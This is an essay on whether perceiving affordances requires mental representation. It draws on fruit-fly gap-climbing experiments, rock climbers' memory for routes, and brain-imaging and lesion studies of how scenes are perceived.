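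A fly's adult size depends partly on how well it ate as a larva, so its genes can't set in advance the widest gap it should try to cross. Krause kept flies in complete darkness from the pupal stage and then tested them in the light. These flies tried to cross a 5 mm gap, which was too wide for them, on half of their approaches, while flies reared normally almost never tried. The dark-reared flies crossed a 3.5 mm gap as often as the others did, so they could see and climb well enough but misjudged which gaps were too wide. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion*, a review of work on insects and robots, describes the default state of a newly hatched fly as "very large".

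### Learning one's size by walking

Flies correct this by walking around in the light, even if they never climb a gap. When a fly walks, nearby things shift across its eye, an effect called motion parallax. A step of length *s* shifts an object at distance *D* to the fly's side by about *s*/*D* radians. An object 4 mm away shifts by about 14 degrees when a fly takes a 1 mm step, and by about 11 degrees when a smaller fly takes a 0.8 mm step. So in the same surroundings, a fly with longer legs sees more movement per step.

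To test whether flies learn from this, Krause let dark-reared flies walk among vertical stripes for ten minutes. The next day, the flies tried to cross the 5 mm gap on only 10% of approaches. Because a fly's eye is made of separate facets, stripes of certain widths seem to it not to move, or to move the wrong way. Flies that walked among those stripes learned nothing, although they had as much light and exercise as the others.

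Krause also tried to teach flies a false size. Dark-reared flies walked on a small seesaw between two screens while the stripes drifted along with them at half the average walking speed, so each step shifted the stripes across their view by about half the normal amount. The next day these flies behaved as smaller flies would, trying to cross a 4.5 mm gap on 20% of approaches, compared with 50% for flies that had walked past stationary stripes.

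The 4.5 mm gap was a poor way to show that the flies were wrong about themselves, because hardly any fly can cross it. The flies with the false training behaved more sensibly there than the flies with the true training. A fly that refused a gap it could easily have crossed would be better evidence. The drifting stripes may also have only made flies less keen to climb. Flies can become more eager without being bigger. In *A screen for constituents of motor control and decision making in Drosophila*, researchers silenced particular neurons, and some strains of fly then tried wide gaps unusually often. In many of those strains, this was because the flies set off sooner and had more time to try.

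The learning lasts. After Krause moved day-old flies from the light into darkness for 21 days, they still almost never tried the 5 mm gap. *Memory research* (2019), Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's account of the paper that Krause, Laura Spindler, Strauss and colleagues published that year, gives the time in the light as three days, followed by 21 in the dark. It describes the memory as the most permanent yet found in fruit flies. Stress can erase the memory in the first two hours after training, but after that it seems to be fixed. The falsely trained flies still refused the gap after Krause gave them 15 minutes with stationary stripes the next day.

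The permanence of the fly's learning is unusual, since adults on blocks take about half an hour to adjust and infants relearn edges with each new posture. It makes sense because an adult fly's hard outer skeleton can't grow. But the permanence makes it awkward to describe everything the fly does at the gap as pickup, which Gibson said involved no memory. Flies with mutations in either of two genes that matter for learning, *rutabaga* and *dunce*, tried 5 mm gaps on 80 to 90% of approaches, whether the flies were small or large.

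### A body size or a setting

Strauss's group uses both vocabularies. Krause's title refers to a learned "body model", while Strauss told the university that the insects "seem to have calibrated themselves for the rest of their lives". The thesis also proposes a mechanism. While a fly walks, the command to walk and the resulting parallax arrive together and strengthen a connection between two groups of neurons. Longer steps produce more parallax and so a stronger connection. The stronger the connection, the less parallax from the far side of a gap is needed to set off climbing. If this is right, the fly has a setting for how much parallax makes an attempt worthwhile, and no separate record of its leg length.

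*Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* describes a simulated six-legged robot that stores its size in much the same way, as the adjustable threshold of a single artificial neuron. Whenever the robot wrongly predicted whether it could reach a gate within twelve steps, the threshold shifted a little. Versions of the robot with shins 10% or 30% shorter learned different thresholds. The robot shows that a single number can be enough to store body size for this kind of prediction, but it learned that number from failed and successful attempts, whereas flies can learn their size without attempting a gap.

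That difference matters for Gibson's followers, who usually explain calibration by practice at the same action or one much like it. Walking adjusts a fly's decisions about climbing, whereas months of crawling past edges do little to help infants decide whether to walk over one. Infants therefore look more like Gibson's perceivers, who calibrate one activity at a time, while flies look more as if they carry a fact about themselves from one activity to another.

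The fly's decision to climb may also be separate from the movements that carry it out. In *Visual targeting of motor actions in climbing Drosophila*, Triphan, Poeck and colleagues (2010) reported two mutant strains that correctly decided to climb but then aimed in the wrong direction. This would fit the idea that the fly judges a gap climbable before it works out how to cross. But Krause later found that one of these strains, *ocelliless*, tried to cross even a 6 mm gap on 30 to 50% of approaches, so its decisions were also faulty.

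A Gibsonian can call whatever the fly stores a calibration, so finding that it stores something won't settle the matter. It would help more to know what else the stored value guides. Researchers could give flies the false training with drifting stripes, then test them at many gap widths and on a different task, such as reaching up to a ledge or squeezing through a slot. If the flies were only less keen, they would try less often at every width. If they had learned a smaller size, they would try narrow gaps as often as before but give up at a narrower width, even on gaps they could cross. If they also gave up on ledges they could reach and squeezed into slots too narrow for them, a single record of body size would explain the results much better than a setting for gap climbing alone.

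## Rock climbers who remember and plan routes

Infants at a drop-off, flies at a gap and rock climbers looking at the next hold can all see what they face while they decide what to do. Gibson's theory handles such cases most easily. But climbers also memorise routes and rehearse them at home, where no light from the wall reaches them. Indoor climbing is convenient for studying this because route setters can arrange the holds so that everyone can climb the wall, or only experts, or nobody.

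### What climbers remember of a wall

In 2002 Boschker, Bakker and Michaels compared 7 expert climbers, 4 novices and 9 people without climbing experience. The participants reproduced the positions and orientations of a climbing wall's 23 holds on a scale model. The experts recalled more, and recalled holds in clusters. They focused on what the holds were good for and neglected their structural features. The inexperienced participants recalled no clusters and reported almost only structural features.

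The experts behaved as Gibson said everyone does, noticing what things afford and ignoring their qualities. The inexperienced participants did the opposite, which fits poorly with his view that even infants notice the meaning of a thing first. His followers can answer that a climbing wall offers little to someone who can't climb, and that people can always report qualities when an experimenter asks for them. The groups were also very small.

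Pezzulo, Barca, Bocconi and Borghi (2010) designed an experiment that could rule out the possibility that experts simply remember climbing walls better. They showed novice and expert climbers three routes, one easy, one difficult, and one impossible to climb but with visually prominent holds. After a distracting task, the participants wrote down the holds of each route. According to *Expertise affects representation structure and categorical activation of grasp postures in climbing*, the routes were shown as photographs, the score was the number of holds recalled in the correct sequence, and only experts could have climbed the difficult route. Experts did better than novices on the difficult route but not on the other two.

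| | Easy route | Difficult route | Impossible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| If experts remember all routes better | experts ahead | experts ahead | experts ahead |
| If people remember whatever stands out | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| If people remember what they can climb | no difference | experts ahead | no difference |
| What the experiment found | no difference | experts ahead | no difference |

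The impossible route is the important control. The experts may have done no better on the easy route because both groups remembered nearly all of it, but that can't explain why they did no better on the impossible one. Both groups saw the same photograph of the difficult route, so the difference in recall there must come from the climbers.

Pezzulo and his colleagues attributed the result to motor simulation. On this account, seeing the holds activates the processes that would control the climb, without the limbs moving, and this simulation helps people remember the sequence. Novices can't simulate moves they can't make, and nobody can simulate an impossible climb.

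*Learning Is Better with the Hands Free* points out that the experts may instead have used a deliberate strategy, such as imagining the route. Knowledge could also explain their better recall. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, and chess takes no athletic skill. Expert climbers may likewise recognise familiar sequences of moves in a difficult route and find none in an impossible one. Testing experts who have injured a hand could help separate knowledge from ability. They should recall the difficult route as novices do if memory depends on what people can do now, but the injury shouldn't matter if memory depends on what they know.

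Knowledge explains more recent results at least as well as simulation does. In *Mechanisms underlying superior memory of skilled climbers in indoor bouldering*, 60 climbers, 20 each at intermediate, advanced and elite level, watched an expert demonstrate a boulder (a short climb on a low wall) and had two minutes to rehearse it. The better climbers remembered more holds and movements, and so did those who knew more about climbing movements. Better climbers in such a group also tend to know more, so the study can't show whether skill or knowledge, or both, helps memory.

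Climbers often mime the moves with their hands while they look at a route. If simulated movement helps memory, real movement might help too. *The effect of route presentation and climbing strategy in competitive bouldering* (2019) tested this on a real wall. Participants looked at possible and impossible routes, with or without miming, then subtracted numbers as a distraction before naming the holds. They recalled possible routes better than impossible ones, and miming made no difference. Sugi and Ishihara (2019), in *Climbing Wall Observation and Route Memorization*, report the same pattern regardless of participants' expertise.

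Defenders of simulation can say that miming adds nothing because the simulation is already running. But comparing possible and impossible routes is weaker than comparing experts and novices. The two routes must differ in their holds or spacing, and whatever makes a route impossible may also make it harder to remember, for example because its holds don't form a neat line. The same paper's other experiment found that easy routes had the advantage mainly when people saw a real wall instead of a monitor, and Pezzulo's participants had only photographs.

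Declerck (2015), in *How we remember what we can do*, objects to simulation on more general grounds. We are aware of far too many affordances at once for the brain to simulate them all, and we see many actions as possible that we could not do ourselves, or could not do now. Both points count against simulation as a general account of how we perceive affordances. They are weaker objections to the account of route recall, because the experimenters showed each person a single sequence, and one sequence is not too many to simulate.

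### Reading a route from the ground

Climbers usually study the wall from below before an attempt. *Embodied planning in climbing* (2024) reports how 18 male climbers studied a wall of 21 holds. Coaches had agreed on the best route, which used 10 of the hand-holds, and had added other holds that offered a shorter but trickier way up. Each climber had up to two minutes to look at the wall from 4 m away while wearing an eye tracker, and then climbed it.

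Counting each of the 21 holds once for each of the 18 climbers gives 378 cases. Climbers used the hold in 159 of the 244 cases where they had looked at it (65%), but in only 5 of the 134 where they had not (4%). They had looked at the holds they later used for about 755 milliseconds on average, compared with 397 for those they did not use. Climbers with more years of training looked at more of the coaches' holds and climbed faster.

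So climbers' movements on the wall are closely connected with what they looked at from the ground. But the layout of the wall could explain much of this, because climbers tend to both look at and use the holds on the obvious line. They could also look again on the way up, so the study doesn't show that they remembered a plan from the ground.

Looking at a route from the ground differs from looking at the next step of a staircase, because the climber has to judge a reach from a position they have not yet taken up. But on level ground, with the foot of a vertical wall in view, the light gives the height of each hold in units of eye height, by the same trigonometry as for steps. Suppose the climber's eyes are 1.6 m high and the wall is 4 m away, so the foot of the wall is below eye level by an angle whose tangent is 0.4. One hold is above eye level by an angle whose tangent is 0.2, and another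 by an angle whose tangent is 0.4. Their heights are then (0.4 + 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5 and (0.4 + 0.4)/0.4 = 2 eye heights. The climber can therefore detect from the ground that the gap between them is half an eye height, or 80 cm.

Experts don't seem to be better at judging a single reach. Walsh, Seifert and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of expertise upon perceived reach- and grasp-ability in rock climbers*, asked 10 climbers and 10 non-climbers to estimate the farthest distance at which they could reach or grasp a hold. They varied the size of the hold and whether participants stood on one foot or two. The climbers were no more accurate. *The influence of skill and task complexity on perception of nested affordances* compared advanced with intermediate climbers. The advanced climbers could reach further but judged their own limits no more accurately. If experts plan better, it is probably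 because of how they combine moves.

A climber planning a route also has to allow for tired arms. *Changes in the perception of action possibilities while climbing* reports that when people climbed to exhaustion, their judgements of how far they could reach largely followed how far they really could. That fits Gibson's theory, because they were judging their reach at that moment. But a climber planning a route from the ground has fresh arms, and neither the light nor the feel of those arms specifies how far they will reach after ten hard moves.

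### Representation-hungry problems

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or abstract properties whose physical instances have little in common. They granted that simple creatures might get about without representations, or inner stand-ins for the world, because their surroundings can guide them. But in a representation-hungry problem the surroundings don't, at least on the face of it, supply enough information, so something internal has to supply the rest.

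Planning a route partly fits this description. At the foot of the wall, the holds are present and the light carries rich information about them, but the climb and the climber's fatigue on the last moves are still only possibilities. Writing down the holds from memory after the photograph is removed fits much better, because nothing in the room specifies them. Climbability may also count as abstract, since a ladder, a crack in a cliff and a line of plastic holds have little in common physically.

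Most writers on climbing strategy take stored representations for granted. *Role of strategic planning in climbing performance*, a study of 30 semi-finalists in a bouldering competition, treats a climber's repertoire of moves as "high-level knowledge structures stored in long-term memory". This is the study's starting assumption, so it is not evidence against Gibson.

### Replies from Gibsonians and enactivists

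*Role of route previewing strategies on climbing fluency and exploratory movements* gives the usual Gibsonian account of expertise. A hold's shape, size, texture and orientation together afford a certain grip, and a combination of holds affords a position from which the climber can reach the next one. Affordances are therefore "nested", with reaching and grasping as parts of climbing. By looking at a route before climbing it, climbers may become sensitive to these larger patterns.

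This account explains the pattern in Pezzulo's results quite well. On the difficult route, experts detect how one hold leads to the next, while novices see unconnected holds. On an impossible route, a climber may be able to grip each hold, but no position on one lets them reach the next, so there is no larger pattern for anyone to detect. The account also explains why the experts in the earlier study recalled holds in clusters.

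But it explains only what people pick up while the route is in view, and Pezzulo's participants wrote the holds down later. *Perceiving and Remembering Affordances for Others Are Continuous Processes* answers in Gibsonian terms that there is no clear boundary between perceiving and remembering, because detecting information always takes time. This is reasonable for a climber looking over a wall for two minutes. It is much less convincing once the wall is out of sight and the climber has been busy with something else, because there is no information left to detect. Extending perception that far also means giving up Gibson's claim that pickup involves no memory.

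Enactivists, who think the mind consists more in skilled activity than in inner models, have another answer. *Enactive planning in rock climbing* (2021) treats reading a route and visualising it as parts of a single activity of continually responding to the wall's affordances. This activity includes "marking", in which a person goes through moves in a reduced form, as dancers do in rehearsal. Hernandez and Kronsted (2024), in *Integrating Rock Climbing into the Mathematics Curriculum*, similarly stress that climbers sometimes back off to reassess, so that planning and climbing shape each other. This account describes a climber at the wall well, but it also has to explain what a climber lying in bed the night before is responding to.

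Degenaar and Myin address that question most directly in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, where they argue that the absence of a thing is never enough by itself to show that someone represents it. They imagine a woman who for years has walked round a sideboard in her hallway. One day somebody removes it, and in the dark she still walks the same curve. If she needed no representation to avoid the sideboard when it was there, its removal can't have given her one.

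They treat imagery in the same way. Many researchers think that imagining something involves repeating much of what one does when seeing it. People who picture an object tend to make the same eye movements as when looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. If seeing is an activity that needs no representation, then imagining could be a partial, mostly hidden repetition of that activity. For abstract properties, they give the example of a piece of iron that moves when someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it. These very different causes have the same effect, but nobody would say that the iron's movement represents them.

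Applied to climbers, this suggests that they recall a route by covertly climbing it again, with each move leading to the next. It also explains why experts recall more than novices only on the difficult route, since novices lack the skill to re-enact that route and no one has the skill to re-enact the impossible one. This account is very close to Pezzulo's simulation account, but it doesn't claim that the simulation represents anything. A stored picture of the wall would explain the result less well, because a picture should preserve an impossible route as faithfully as a possible one. Any representation that accounts for the finding has to depend on what climbers can do, or at least on what they know about climbing.

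The difficulty for re-enactment is that a skill is general. An expert can climb thousands of routes, but after the distracting task they must re-enact this one. The woman in the hallway formed her habit over years, whereas the climber saw the photograph only briefly. So something in the climber changed while they looked. The change depends on which route they saw, guides what they write down, and can lead them to write down the wrong hold. That is very close to an internal state that represents the route correctly or incorrectly. Degenaar and Myin could call it an altered readiness to respond and deny that it stands in for anything. They are right that the iron's movement represents nothing, but no later process uses that movement to find out what moved the iron, whereas the climber uses the changed state to answer a question about the route. They also allow, when discussing the iron, that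 someone could argue that a cognitive process represents something because of its wider role. They say only that this is a different argument from the one about abstract properties.

Planning also involves choice. A climber looking at the coaches' wall could consider the shorter, trickier way up and reject it without trying it. Degenaar and Myin note that people can control imagery in a way they can't control seeing, but they leave aside whether this control requires representation. A habit carried out in the dark is a poor model for comparing two sequences of moves and rejecting one. Degenaar and Myin's only suggestion about sophisticated thought in general is that it might consist in skills with public symbols, such as words, that a person keeps using when the symbols are out of sight. They don't develop this suggestion, and a climber who thinks through a route in terms of grips and body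 positions may not be using words at all.

Facchin (2026), who wants a theory of mind without representations, concedes in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that earlier replies have not convinced the other side, and proposes to defuse the challenge instead of meeting it. Facchin's version of the challenge is also more modest than the one Degenaar and Myin attack. On this version, general conclusions against representation are premature while nobody has a good representation-free account of how people deal with what is absent or abstract. Showing that absence doesn't *necessitate* representation does not answer it. To answer it for climbers, someone would have to explain, without representations, how a person remembers a particular route through several minutes of subtraction, and why they remember it better when they could climb it.

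## What brain recordings and brain damage show

Neuroscientists can search the brain for whatever lets a climber remember a route, and many now write that parts of the visual cortex *represent* affordances. But most of their evidence comes from scanning people as they look at photographs of places, so it concerns what happens while a scene is in view, not what people remember of it later.

### Paths through rooms

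Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the blood that follow neural activity, shows that several patches of the visual cortex respond more strongly to scenes than to faces. One of these is the occipital place area (OPA), near the back of the head. In 2017 Bonner and Epstein reported that activity there reflects the routes available through a room.

The later paper *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* summarises the experiment. People in the scanner saw 50 photographs of indoor places for 1.5 seconds each and pressed a button whenever they saw a bathroom. Other people had used a computer mouse to draw the paths they would take through each place. Places with similar paths tended to produce similar activity in the OPA, even though the people in the scanner were only looking for bathrooms.

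*Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* extends this to moving views. Participants saw views from a walk through a scene that had either two open doorways or an open doorway on one side and a painting on the other. A painting is also a rectangle on a wall, but people can't walk through it. The researchers concluded that the OPA represents where the open doorways are.

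### Six ways of moving

Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and their colleagues at the University of Amsterdam wanted to know whether the brain also distinguishes places by other kinds of movement, including climbing. They began by collecting 231 photographs of indoor, natural and built outdoor scenes, which 152 people labelled online (Bartnik and Groen, 2023, *Humans and CNNs see differently*). About 22 people labelled each photograph for the actions it allowed (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing), and similar numbers labelled its objects, materials, type of place and overall properties.

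Labels and blood flow have no common unit, so the researchers used representational similarity analysis. They compared the photographs with one another, once by the labels and once by the brain activity, and then checked whether the two sets of comparisons agreed. Suppose that the annotators labelled four photographs like this:

| | Walk | Cycle | Drive | Swim | Boat | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
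| Park path | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Street | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lake | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Rock face | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

For each pair of photographs, the researcher calculates the correlation between the two rows and subtracts it from 1. The result is near 0 for photographs with similar labels and above 1 for photographs whose labels tend to be opposite. The researcher then does the same with the activity that each photograph produces at many points in a brain area. With invented figures for the brain, the comparison might look like this:

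| Pair | Dissimilarity of labels | Dissimilarity of brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Path and street | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Path and rock face | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| Street and rock face | 1.37 | 0.85 |
| Lake and rock face | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Path and lake | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Street and lake | 1.69 | 0.95 |

The pairs fall in roughly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.77. If activity in the area were unrelated to the actions, the correlation would on average be zero. The Amsterdam group used 90 of their photographs in the scanner, which gives 4,005 pairs instead of six.

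In the labels alone, the dissimilarities for objects, materials, type of place and overall properties correlated with one another at 0.61 on average, but those for actions correlated with them at only 0.30. According to the group's conference abstract *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), all the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variation in the action labels. So knowing what is in a photograph is a poor guide to what people think they could do there, at least with labels of this kind. Climbing formed a separate dimension from swimming and boating, which shared one, and from cycling and driving, which shared another.

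Bartnik and Groen scanned 12 people, and the group had scanned 20 by 2024. Each person saw every photograph 18 times. In different sessions they labelled the actions, labelled the objects, or did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen. In the first 12 people, the action labels matched the activity in all three scene-selective areas better than any other set of labels did. *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025), the full paper, reports that the match is independent of objects, materials, type of place and overall properties. This matters because lakes and streets differ in what they contain as well as in what people can do there.

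By contrast, an earlier study by Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, found that a much broader set of actions shaped people's judgements of scenes but was not strongly reflected in scene-selective cortex. Bartnik and Groen suggested that such disagreements may depend on which actions and places researchers choose. If so, the result for six ways of getting about may not hold for every action a place affords.

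Groen told the university that the brain registers possible actions automatically, but the evidence for this is mixed. The 2024 abstract describes the match as task-dependent, because it was closer when people labelled actions or objects than when they did the unrelated task. The 2025 paper describes it as independent of the task. Both could be right if the match is always present but becomes closer when people attend to the photographs. Still, these participants labelled actions for the same photographs in one session, so they may have kept thinking about actions in the others. Bonner and Epstein's bathroom task is better evidence that the processing is automatic.

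The study also leaves out part of what makes something an affordance. Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, complains that definitions are chaotic and finds agreement only that affordances depend on the organism and relate to action. But the Amsterdam labels give each photograph a single score for climbing, regardless of who is in the scanner. A 72 cm step is climbable for Tom and not for Ines, and an average over annotators can't capture that difference. Researchers could scan short and tall people while they look at steps of many heights. If activity in some area changed at about 66 cm for Ines and 79 cm for Tom, that activity would be much closer to a response to climbability.

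### What the networks captured

The Amsterdam group also compared people with deep neural networks, to see whether features useful for naming things also capture what people can do with them. Bartnik and Groen tested AlexNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50, all trained to classify places, and found that they matched people's labels for overall properties best and their labels for actions worst. In 2024 the group found that CLIP, which learns from images together with text, predicted both the labels and the brain activity better.

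The 2025 paper tested networks trained on objects, places and other visual tasks. Training a network directly on the action labels, or using verbal descriptions of the actions, brought it closer to people's answers, but none of the tested models matched them fully. The University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) lists GPT-4 among the models that did worse than people.

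Groen explains the gap by saying that people connect perception to their experience of a physical world, while the models exist only in a computer. That may be part of the reason, but the study doesn't show it, and networks without bodies improved just by learning from labels. In the networks tested, learning to name objects and places did not bring with it much of what people perceive about actions, which is the result most relevant to climbability.

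### How soon it appears

fMRI is too slow to show when the brain distinguishes one action from another. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is much faster. In 2025 the Amsterdam group reported EEG results in *Temporal misalignment in scene perception*. Information about possible actions appeared within 200 milliseconds of seeing a photograph, at different moments from information about objects and about simple image features. By combining EEG with fMRI, the researchers traced it to the OPA and the parahippocampal place area, but not to the medial place area. The networks predicted the early EEG responses well, mainly because they captured simple image features.

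Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues (2026), in *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex*, repeated Bonner and Epstein's experiment with the same rooms and 14 new people. They again found that activity in the OPA matched the paths people draw. But across the whole brain, the match was strongest in early visual cortex, which handles visual signals before they reach the OPA, and especially in the parts that respond to the lower half of the view. Magnetic recordings showed the match from about 110 milliseconds.

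They also asked 72 other people to draw the exits after glimpses of different lengths. After 33 milliseconds the drawings hardly resembled those made with unlimited time (a correlation of 0.06). After 132 milliseconds the correlation was 0.55, and longer glimpses barely improved it. Silson (2026), in *Navigational affordances emerge stably with brief stimulus exposure*, found nearly the same pattern with a mixture of indoor and outdoor scenes from the Amsterdam set. The brain goes on working after the picture has gone, so it may take longer than 132 milliseconds to finish.

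This speed makes it unlikely that people find a way out of a room by deliberate reasoning. But it doesn't rule out the fast, fixed routines that Fodor and Pylyshyn counted as inference, because neural signals can pass through several stages in a tenth of a second.

The role of early visual cortex fits less well with the claim that the brain represents affordances, because these areas respond mainly to simple features such as edges at particular places in the view. Perhaps they respond to an unbroken stretch of floor, which is also where people draw their paths. Zamboni and colleagues doubt that simple features explain the match between brain activity and drawn paths, because it remained after they controlled for a standard summary of the edges and detail in each image. But that summary doesn't include every simple feature, and they suggest that people may look for continuity in the lower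 part of the view. That would fit Gibson's theory, because he thought people pick up patterns in the light that go with open floor.

### What "represents" means in these papers

When these neuroscientists write that a brain area represents affordances, their evidence is usually that scenes offering similar actions produce similar activity there. For example, *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* reports "a representation of affordances" in the right entorhinal cortex because activity there was more similar for situations that allowed more of the same actions.

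Decoding relies on similar reasoning. Researchers train a program to predict what a person is looking at from their brain activity, and if it does better than chance, they conclude that the activity contains that information. In *Where do I go?*, a program predicted the number and position of open doors from people's EEG with 35.8% accuracy, compared with 14.3% expected by chance.

But experimenters can extract information that the brain doesn't use. Pupils narrow in bright light, so a program could tell snowfields from caves by the size of people's pupils, but nobody would say that a narrow pupil represents snow. On most philosophical accounts, a state represents something only if some part of the system uses it as a stand-in for that thing. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a correlation doesn't help an animal that can't exploit it, and the same objection applies to a correlation between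 a staircase and activity in the visual cortex.

Researchers could test whether the brain uses such activity by changing it. If producing the activity that normally goes with a doorway on the left makes people go left even when the doorway is on the right, the brain probably uses that activity to find the way. Brain damage is a cruder version of this experiment.

### A patient who found things by their use

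In 2001, Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch reported on a man they called MP, who had unilateral neglect after damage to the right side of his brain. People with this condition tend to miss things on one side of space. MP was slow to find an object among others, and sometimes couldn't find it at all, when the researchers gave him its name or colour. He did much better when they told him what he could do with it, such as drink from it.

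*Intelligent action guidance and the use of mixed representational formats* adds that MP found objects the experimenters had invented as easily as familiar ones, so he wasn't just recalling what familiar objects are for. Two other patients with neglect did better with names, so the descriptions of actions weren't simply easier to follow. In a second study, *Knowing What You Need But Not What You Want*, Humphreys and Riddoch (2002) found that MP's advantage with actions grew as they added objects to the display and shrank when they replaced the objects with words, so something about the objects themselves must have helped him.

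This fits Gibson's idea that we notice what a thing affords without first noticing its qualities one by one. But MP could name objects and colours when he saw them singly, and had trouble using them to search. Humphreys and Riddoch explained his success by proposing that he kept in mind a "template" of the action, which the right object activated. A template that guides a search for something not yet found looks like a representation, although a Gibsonian could call it a readiness to respond to certain things. The case therefore supports Gibson's claim about what people notice much better than his claim about how they notice it.

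Another patient had trouble ignoring an affordance. *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* reports that Riddoch and colleagues asked a woman with a degenerative brain disease to pick up a cup with the hand on the same side as the cup. When the cup was on her left with its handle pointing right, she tended to use her right hand. She did this less often when the cup was upside down, although the handle was in the same place. So her choice of hand depended on more than whether she could grasp the handle. The difference may be due to her familiarity with cups, or to the fact that an upside-down cup doesn't afford drinking.

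### Two visual streams

Visual signals leave the early visual cortex by two main routes. The ventral stream runs along the lower part of the brain and is important for recognising things. The dorsal stream runs towards the top and is important for guiding movement. In *Two visual systems and two theories of perception*, Norman (2002) proposed that Gibson was broadly right about the dorsal stream and that theories that treat perception as inference are broadly right about the ventral one.

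Much of the evidence comes from a woman known as DF, whose ventral stream was damaged by carbon monoxide poisoning. She couldn't tell a triangle from a circle or report the angle of a slot, but she could turn a card to match the slot and put it through. When she walked, she got past obstacles as well as other people did, but she was much worse at estimating the obstacles' height. She would presumably also be better at climbing a step than at saying how high it was.

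Norman describes the dorsal stream as fast and mostly unconscious. It measures things relative to the body and stores information only briefly, whereas the ventral stream compares what it receives with memories. A patient with damage to her dorsal stream pointed at targets more accurately after a five-second delay than straight away, while healthy people were less accurate after the delay. Norman attributes this to the ventral stream, which has a longer memory, taking over after a few seconds. DF, a patient who relied on her dorsal stream, grasped objects badly with one eye closed, but she improved when she could move her head, as Gibson would have expected.

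The division is less clear in healthy people. Norman cites an experiment in which the horizontal-vertical illusion changed people's judgements of a line but not how wide they opened their fingers to grasp it. Other researchers found that illusions affected both, and Norman calls the results on size equivocal. On stairs, a version of the same illusion makes people lift their feet higher. If the dorsal stream controls the feet, illusions can sometimes affect it.

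Norman's proposal also supports Gibson less than it seems to. Warren's participants said which steps they could climb, and DF's case suggests that such reports depend on the ventral stream. By Norman's division, some of the best evidence for Gibson would then concern the wrong system. Norman also holds that people pick up affordances with little or no consciousness, whereas Gibson thought that the brink of a cliff *looks* dangerous. Hansen adds that DF could grasp objects but often didn't grasp them by the part suited to their use, such as the handle of a hammer. So the dorsal stream may be enough for climbing a step but not for knowing how to use a hammer, let alone a postbox.

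Ecological psychologists had a more basic objection. In *The primacy of ecological realism*, Mace replied that Gibson's main question was how an animal comes to perceive its environment and not something else. When someone recognises a distant figure as their friend John, we can identify the brain events involved without explaining how those events refer to John. Mace thinks theories of inference can't explain this, and that locating inference in the ventral stream doesn't help. He is right that locating a process doesn't explain it, but this is also true of the dorsal stream. Cells there respond to the shape, size and orientation of objects, so neuroscientists can say that the dorsal stream represents these properties. Finding that information pickup happens there would not show that it works without representation.

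### Resonance as an alternative

If the brain doesn't represent a step as climbable, Gibson's followers need to say what it does instead. Gibson spoke of resonance but thought the word was vague. The philosopher Vicente Raja has tried to make the idea precise with the mathematics of systems that change over time. On his account, resonance means that the pattern in the light that guides an animal's movement also shapes the changes in its nervous system. Matthieu de Wit and Rob Withagen, who have asked what a Gibsonian neuroscience would look like, likewise want to study the brain as one part of a system that includes the animal's body and surroundings.

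A diving gannet may use the expansion of the water in its view to time when it folds its wings. A resonance theorist would look for neural activity that changes along with this expansion. In a person looking at a staircase, the activity would have to track the height of each step as a fraction of the person's eye height.

Some neuroscientists want to join the two traditions in a different way. *Conscious and nonconscious thought* describes neurons in the frontal and parietal cortex that accumulate evidence until the brain settles on an action, and treats a percept as a provisional commitment to do what an object affords. On this reading, Gibson meant that we perceive the outcomes of computation, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about information pickup. The proposal may still be good, but it uses his vocabulary for a theory he would probably have opposed.

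Finding brain activity that tracks a step's height in eye heights would not decide between resonance and representation, because one could say that the neurons represent that ratio. Testing whether the brain also uses other quantities would be more informative. If Tom works out that a step is 72 cm high and compares this with his legs, some activity in his brain should track the height in centimetres, and that activity should be the same in Ines when she looks at the same step. If both instead resonate to height in eye heights, Ines's response to a 60 cm step should match Tom's response to a 72 cm one, since each is 0.40 of the observer's eye height. Failing to find activity that tracks centimetres would be weak evidence for resonance, though, because a scanner can miss a great deal.

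If perceiving an affordance is resonance to a pattern in the light, the response should fade when the pattern disappears, whereas a representation can persist. Zamboni and colleagues showed each room for half a second, and the part of the brain's response that they could attribute specifically to paths appeared only while the room was visible. This fits the resonance account, but the result did not hold up under a stricter statistical correction, and participants who were only looking had no reason to keep the room in mind.

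Gibsonians can fairly object that lying still and looking at photographs is hardly perceiving in their sense. *Parietal maps of visual signals for bodily action planning* similarly notes that testing how the brain responds to possible locomotion would require recording from people who are free to move. But memory poses the greatest challenge to the resonance account, and it can be studied in a scanner. Researchers could show climbers a route, take it away, and scan the climbers while they subtract numbers. If brain activity during the subtraction predicted which holds each climber later wrote down, including the wrong ones, resonance could not explain it, because light from the route would no longer be reaching the climber.

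## Whether there is any reason to posit representational vehicles

If resonance, or some other form of pickup, explains how animals perceive affordances, it is fair to ask why anyone should believe in representations in the first place. The argument against them has four lines:

1. Pickup explains how animals perceive affordances.
2. Pickup needs no representational mechanism.
3. Psychologists posited representations mainly in order to explain perception.
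4. So there is little reason to posit representational vehicles at all.

This is a fuller version of the argument that Drayson takes to be the essence of Gibson's view. A vehicle is the physical state that carries a representation's content.

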